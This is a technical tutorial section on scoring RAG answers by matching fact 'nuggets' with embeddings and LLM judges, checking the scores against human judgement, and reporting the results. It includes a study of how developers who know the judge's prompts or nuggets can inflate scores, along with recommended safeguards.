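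Some questions are too vague for any judge to answer consistently. When Abrishamchian and colleagues asked two models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 4, whether a nugget and its negation could both be true, the models agreed 53% of the time, which is hardly better than chance (κ = 0.05). On a more specific check of whether the negation reversed the meaning, read naturally and kept the same names, Gemma gave the same result as Llama for 82% of the nuggets.

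The leaf example shows why the first question is hard. "Shorter days trigger the breakdown of chlorophyll" and "Longer days trigger the breakdown of chlorophyll" could both be true if any change in day length had that effect. A reader who knows the subject takes them as opposites, but a strict logician doesn't. Asking whether the answer states R2 avoids the problem, because the reply is no on either reading.

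### Embeddings select the pairs and a judge decides

A combined matcher uses embeddings to find likely pairs and a judge to decide whether they match. Mun and colleagues' method works this way, as does the one in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* by Zhu and Lazar (2026). Zhu and Lazar compared lists of points that an analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, some written by philosophers and some by language models.

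Zhu and Lazar first reworded every point to begin "Does the response consider", so that a different opening verb wouldn't lower the similarity. Embeddings then proposed close pairs, and GPT-5.4 labelled each pair as matched, nearby or neither, with the dilemma and both lists as context. Zhu and Lazar added this judge because two points with a cosine above 0.70 can still differ in detail, and two below it can express the same concern. This left 5,181 pairs from 100 dilemmas, including the nearby pairs, which make related points instead of the same one.

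For nuggets, the procedure could be:

1. Compute the embeddings and fill in the similarity table as usual.
2. Keep every pair above a low cut-off. This cut-off should be well below the θ that would suit an embedding matcher, because the judge will remove the false matches.
3. Give the judge each remaining pair, along with the question. Ask whether the answer nugget states the reference nugget, contradicts it or does neither.
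4. Apply a one-to-one rule to the accepted pairs, and use the similarities to choose between sets of the same size.

With a cut-off of 0.5, five of the 30 pairs in the leaf example go to the judge. A careful judge accepts A1 with R1, A3 with R3 and A4 with R4, and rejects A2 with both R1 and R2. These are the reader's three pairs, which no single threshold could produce. With a cut-off of 0.7, the pair A1 and R1 never reaches the judge, so only two matches remain and F1 falls from 0.545 to 0.364.

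The same trade-off applies to longer lists. In the next table, 12 reference nuggets and 12 answer nuggets state the same 12 facts, so 12 of the 144 pairs are true matches. The shares of pairs that pass each cut-off are invented, and the last two rows reuse the shares from the earlier threshold example.

| Cut-off | True pairs kept | Wrong pairs kept | Calls to the judge | Calls saved | True matches lost |
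|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 20% | 38 | 106 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 5% | 17 | 127 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 2% | 12 | 132 | 2.4 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 26 calls per answer and recovers about two true matches. This is usually worthwhile, since each lost match lowers the score and the judge can't restore it. If the filter keeps a share $t$ of the true matches and the judge accepts a share $j$ of those, the combined matcher finds a share $t\times j$ of all true matches. For example, a filter that keeps 90% and a judge that accepts 75% would together find about 68%.

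The filter can also improve precision. A judge that accepts 2% of wrong pairs would make about 2.6 false matches among 132 wrong pairs, but only about 0.5 among the 26 that pass a cut-off of 0.5. The real benefit would be smaller, because the wrong pairs that pass are the ones most likely to mislead a judge.

The combined design is most useful when a developer wants to know which answer nugget matched which reference nugget, or when the score requires one-to-one matches. The number of calls alone is not a good reason to choose it. A judge given the whole answer needs only 12 calls to measure recall, or two if it takes ten nuggets at a time, and there is no filter to wrongly discard a match. Another 12 calls could check each answer nugget against the full reference list for precision. A small entailment model needs little enough compute to run on all 144 pairs, so it may not need a filter.

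Published accuracy figures for combined matchers can leave out the matches that the filter discards. Mun and colleagues' F1 scores, for example, cover only the pairs that passed the filter. In the band just below each cut-off, people found one match among 20 pairs (5%), but with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. If 40 of an answer's 144 pairs fell in such a band, a 5% rate would mean losing two matches out of 12. An evaluator should therefore have people label a few hundred discarded pairs, mostly from just below the cut-off, and count the matches they find when calculating recall.

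## Checking the scores against human judgement

A matcher's scores are useful only if they agree with human judgement. Bartles and colleagues checked this agreement on a small scale when they tested whether language models can write answer keys, or lists of reference nuggets, for health questions.

### The health-question study

The 40 questions and their reference answers came from BioGen, a 2024 TREC track on biomedical questions, and experts extracted 498 nuggets from the answers. Bartles and colleagues had 17 language models write nuggets for the same questions, using 12 prompting strategies. They compared these nuggets with the experts' using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a θ of 0.7 and the greedy one-to-one rule. This gave 204 average scores, one for each combination of model and strategy.

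Depending on the strategy, the model sees the question with the reference answer, the documents that the answer cites, ten documents from a search of medical abstracts, or the answer together with documents. Prompts without documents come in two versions, with and without a worked example. When there are documents, the model either reads them all at once or reads them one at a time and updates its list after each. The table gives the best F1 any model reached with each strategy.

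| Given besides the question | No example, or all documents at once | Worked example, or one document at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.0% | 35.3% |
| Reference answer | 68.3% | 76.0% |
| Cited documents | 34.1% | 29.4% |
| Retrieved documents | 20.2% | 24.4% |
| Reference answer and cited documents | 51.5% | 56.4% |
| Reference answer and retrieved documents | 43.8% | 63.0% |

Llama 3.3 reached 76% with the reference answer and a worked example, and 34% from the question alone. The paper's text gives 34% as the best question-only result, but its results table lists 35.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash with a worked example. Documents without the answer didn't raise the best score, and they lowered most models' scores. When the models read all the cited documents at once, 15 of the 17 did worse than with the question alone, and the average fell from 25.3% to 15.7%.

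All 17 models date from early 2025 or before, and newer models have since overtaken them. The scores describe those older models, but the questions they raise about the method still apply.

### What three questions can show

Bartles and colleagues ran the human check on three of the best models and three strategies. People judged 320 generated nuggets against 37 reference nuggets, all from three questions. The researchers conclude that automatic precision and recall are "highly aligned" with the manual values, but they give no correlation. They report automatic F1 but not automatic precision or recall, and their formulas for precision and recall are swapped.

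The human and automatic scores can still be compared roughly using F1. The human F1 in the table is calculated from the human precision and recall in the paper's bar chart, with the bars read in the order of the legend. The last column is the published automatic F1.

| Given besides the question | Model | Human precision | Human recall | Human F1, 3 questions | Automatic F1, 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
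| Nothing | Qwen2.5 (72B) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Nothing | GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Nothing | Llama 3.3 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Reference answer and example | Qwen2.5 (72B) | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Reference answer and example | GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Reference answer and example | Llama 3.3 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Cited documents, all at once | Qwen2.5 (72B) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
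| Cited documents, all at once | GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Cited documents, all at once | Llama 3.3 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The automatic and human F1 scores agree on the order of 33 of the 36 pairs of rows, a τ of 0.83. Most of that agreement comes from pairs of rows with different strategies. Almost any matcher would score lists extracted from the reference answer above lists written without it. Among rows with the same strategy, seven of nine pairs agree. With the cited documents, GPT-4o has the highest automatic score of the three models but the lowest human score.

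The gaps for single rows, such as 0.56 against 0.34 for Llama, could come from the matcher or from the choice of questions. If F1 has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the 95% margin of error for an average is about 0.05 with 40 questions and 0.37 with three. The check therefore supports the claim that the reference answer helped a great deal, but it can't establish which model was better or how often the matcher was wrong. For comparison, Li and colleagues cite an estimate that good rank correlations require about ten questions.

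### Three explanations for a low F1

Llama's 34% from the question alone could mean that the model didn't know the facts, that it gave correct facts that the reference list lacks, or that the matcher missed facts on both lists. The human check contains some evidence for each:

- **The model lacks the fact.** People found 66% of the reference nuggets in Llama's lists, so about a third were missing. Llama may have known some of them and left them out.
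- **The reference lacks the fact.** Llama's nuggets scored 0.75 for correctness but only 0.48 for precision, so many of them were probably true but not on the list.
- **The matcher missed the fact.** The human F1 is well above the automatic one, as it would be if the matcher had missed many rewordings. Automatic scores for the same three questions would be needed to confirm this.

Missing knowledge and gaps in the reference can't explain much of the score Llama lost when it had the reference answer. By human judgement, its precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.67. If both measures count the same matches, its lists had about a quarter fewer facts than the experts' (0.67/0.92 = 0.73). Llama either left facts out or split the answer into fewer, broader facts.

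An evaluator can tell the explanations apart by having people read the unmatched nuggets. If a reference nugget has no match but the full answer states the fact, the matcher or the splitter made an error. If the answer doesn't state the fact, the evaluator can ask the model directly to see whether it can supply it. For an unmatched answer nugget, people first look for the fact on the reference list and then check whether it is true. In the leaf example, this would identify A1 and R1 as a missed match, R5 as an omission, and A5 and A6 as true facts missing from the list. People also need to read a sample of the accepted pairs, because reading only unmatched nuggets would miss A2, which is false but has a match.

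### Agreement at three levels

The program and people can agree at one level and disagree at another, so an evaluator should check three:

1. **Single matches.** People match the lists by hand, and the evaluator counts the program's false and missed matches.
2. **Single answers.** For each question, the evaluator ranks the systems by the program's scores and by people's scores, computes τ between the rankings, and averages τ over the questions.
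3. **The ranking of systems.** The evaluator averages each system's scores over all questions first, and then computes one τ.

For the leaf answer, the program's F1 agrees exactly with the reader's, although one of the program's three pairs is wrong.

In TREC's 2024 RAG track, the fully automatic scores of Pradeep and colleagues agreed with the assessors' scores much better on the overall ranking of systems than on single questions. τ averaged 0.490 when calculated separately for each question, and was 0.328 when every answer to every question was treated as a separate observation. The second figure is probably lower because an automatic list of facts can be harder to match than the human one for one question and easier for the next. Upadhyay and colleagues used the same three calculations in 2025 to check automatic judgments of document relevance, and agreement was again closest for whole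 systems. Papers that report τ therefore need to specify which calculation they used.

Checking single matches takes the most work, but it finds errors that checks at the other levels miss. Li and colleagues used embeddings to pair ten human-written questions about the Murchison meteorite with generated ones. They judged only two pairs to be clear matches, with similarities of 0.732 and 0.745. In the most similar pair, at 0.874, one question asked what method researchers used to discover sugars in the meteorite, and the other asked what that discovery indicates about the origin of life. A threshold θ of 0.7 would accept all three pairs, while a θ of 0.8 would accept only the mismatched pair.

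A high τ for systems can also come from easy comparisons. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Clarke and Dietz compared automatic and manual assessment of 75 systems and found a τ of 0.89. When Clarke and Dietz kept only the top 20 systems, τ fell to 0.51. The experiment was about document relevance, but the same thing can happen with nuggets, because almost any method can tell a very bad system from a good one.

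Li and colleagues tested their own lists on 12 RAGTIME runs, each team's highest-priority run. The τ for these lists hardly changed (0.748, against 0.734 for all 59 runs), but for lists from another method, GINGER, it fell from 0.640 to 0.545. Evaluators should therefore also report τ for the strongest systems alone, since people usually want to compare those.

### How wrong matches can give the right ranking

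Random errors partly cancel when an evaluator averages scores over many questions. If the matcher's error on a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard deviation of the error in an average over 40 questions is about 0.03.

Errors that affect every system equally don't cancel. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for yes-or-no judges that also works for nugget recall. Let $c$ be the share of reference nuggets that a system's answers really cover, $h$ the share of covered nuggets that the matcher credits, and $g$ the share of uncovered nuggets that it wrongly credits. The measured recall is

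$$hc+g(1-c)=g+(h-g)\,c$$

If $h$ and $g$ are the same for all systems and $h$ is larger, the system that covers more nuggets always gets the higher score. With $h=0.6$ and $g=0.2$, systems that cover 70%, 50% and 20% of the nuggets get measured recalls of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.28. The order is right, but 0.16 of the last system's 0.28 comes from facts it never stated, so more than half of its matches are false. This happened with the 2013 pyramid scorer, whose scores had a correlation of 0.93 with manual scores even though about half the units it credited were wrong.

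As with missed matches alone, the ranking can change when the error rates differ between systems. If the second system's $h$ is 0.85, its measured recall rises to 0.525, which is higher than the first system's.

Fiedler found such a reversal with an LLM judge grading biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 17.3 points. The difference $h-g$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The interval excluded the true difference because it accounted for chance but not for the judge's bias.

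*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes correcting raw scores with error rates from a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. Solving the formula for $c$ gives

$$c=\frac{\text{measured recall}-g}{h-g}$$

In the invented example, this correction turns 0.48 back into 0.70. But when Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the correction put Gemma 33 points behind, which was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. Using separate rates for each model gave an interval for Gemma from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Another method that used labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. For nuggets, the labelled pairs should therefore include answers from every system, and the evaluator should distrust any correction when $h-g$ is small.

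### Intervals from resampled questions

Resampling, or bootstrapping, estimates how much the scores depend on which questions happened to be in the test:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute every system's average score on this draw, using the same questions for all of them.
3. Record the scores, the differences between systems, and τ with the human ranking.
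4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded values is the interval.

Using the same questions for all systems makes the intervals for their differences narrower. Suppose two systems' average F1 scores over 40 questions differ by 0.03, and the standard deviation is 0.20 for each system's scores and 0.15 for the differences on single questions. Resampling the same questions for both systems gives an interval of about −0.02 to 0.08. Resampling each system separately would give about −0.06 to 0.12, because it does not account for some questions being hard for both.

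Bartles and colleagues report scores of 34.0% for Llama 3.3, 33.5% for GPT-4o and 33.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash when the models were given only the question. Even if the differences on single questions had a standard deviation of only 10 points, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so these scores are too close to rank the models. The gap between 34% and 76% is far too large to be due to chance. The best of 204 scores is probably inflated somewhat by chance, so a repeat with new questions would probably give a slightly lower maximum.

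Correlations with human judgement also need intervals. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) points out that a published correlation is only an estimate for texts and systems like those tested. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) applies that paper's methods to ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences. On a well-known collection of summaries, the 95% interval for the correlation is −0.09 to 0.84, so the measure could be nearly useless or very good.

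That collection has 11 reference summaries for each text, and *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found that resampling these too makes the intervals wider. If several people have written separate nugget lists for each question, an evaluator can also draw one of their lists at random each time. With a single list, the interval doesn't include the variation that comes from who wrote it. Resampling also doesn't help when the human check covers only three questions, because they allow only ten different draws.

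### When developers know the test

A test's scores can stop agreeing with human judgement once developers know how the test works. *Insider Knowledge* examines this with Crucible, a RAG system that writes its own nuggets, finds sentences in documents that address them, and assembles the sentences into a report. Auto-ARGUE scored Crucible's reports on 19 requests, using nuggets that people had written without help from language models. Its judge was Llama 3.3, which Crucible also used.

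| What the developers use | Effect on the automatic scores |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of what the test measures | 16% to 100% higher than GINGER, a similar system designed for another test |
| The judge's prompts, to filter out sentences | Citation support up 18% to 33%, nuggets per sentence up 11% to 140% |
| The human-written nuggets | Nugget recall up 44% to 59% |
| Both the nuggets and the prompts | 0.97 to 0.99 on all measures |

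The percentages are relative to the scores without that knowledge. Filtering mostly lowered nugget recall, because it only removes sentences.

The higher-scoring reports aren't necessarily better. When the researchers read two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one generated with both the nuggets and the prompts, they disagreed about which had more relevant facts. But one of them found the second report's citations more faithful, so part of the gain in score may reflect a real improvement.

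The results from TREC 2025 also suggest that the judge can miss differences that people see. In the RAGTIME track, filtering citations with the judge's prompts raised Crucible's automatic citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where people judged the citations, scores for different versions ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

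Developers can gain from this even without a leak, by guessing what is on the reference list. Crucible independently generated one of the human-written questions, about how much a court ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Guessing should be even easier when a language model drafted the list.

The study didn't test embedding matchers. These matchers have no prompt for a developer to copy, but a developer who has the reference nuggets can submit them as the answer and get an F1 of 1. *Insider Knowledge* recommends running tests on platforms that hide the nuggets and prompts from developers, as TREC's Auto-Judge track does.

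### What to publish with the scores

Small details of the scoring can change the results. Li and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with the same human-written nuggets and got a τ of 0.63 instead of 0.73. They attribute the difference to randomness in the language model and to a stricter version of Auto-ARGUE.

The table lists what a report of nugget scores should state, with the health-question study as an example.

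| Item | What to state | Bartles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference list | Who wrote it, from what sources, and nuggets per question | 498 nuggets from 40 answers, with at least two reviewers for each |
| Answer list | The splitter or prompt, and nuggets per answer | Full prompts, but no average length |
| Encoder | Exact name and version, and any prefix | all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with a link but no version |
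| Threshold | θ, how the evaluator set it, and results at nearby values | 0.7, from ten sets compared by hand, with no other values |
| Matching rule | One-to-one or free, greedy or optimal | Greedy one-to-one |
| Formulas | Precision, recall, F1 and the averaging method | Precision and recall swapped, averaging not stated |
| Error rates | False and missed matches on labelled pairs, for each system | None |
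| Human agreement | Results at all three levels, and the number of questions | Average ratings for three questions, with no correlation |
| Uncertainty | Intervals from resampled questions | None |
| Access | Whether developers could see the nuggets or the scoring program | Questions and reference answers already public |
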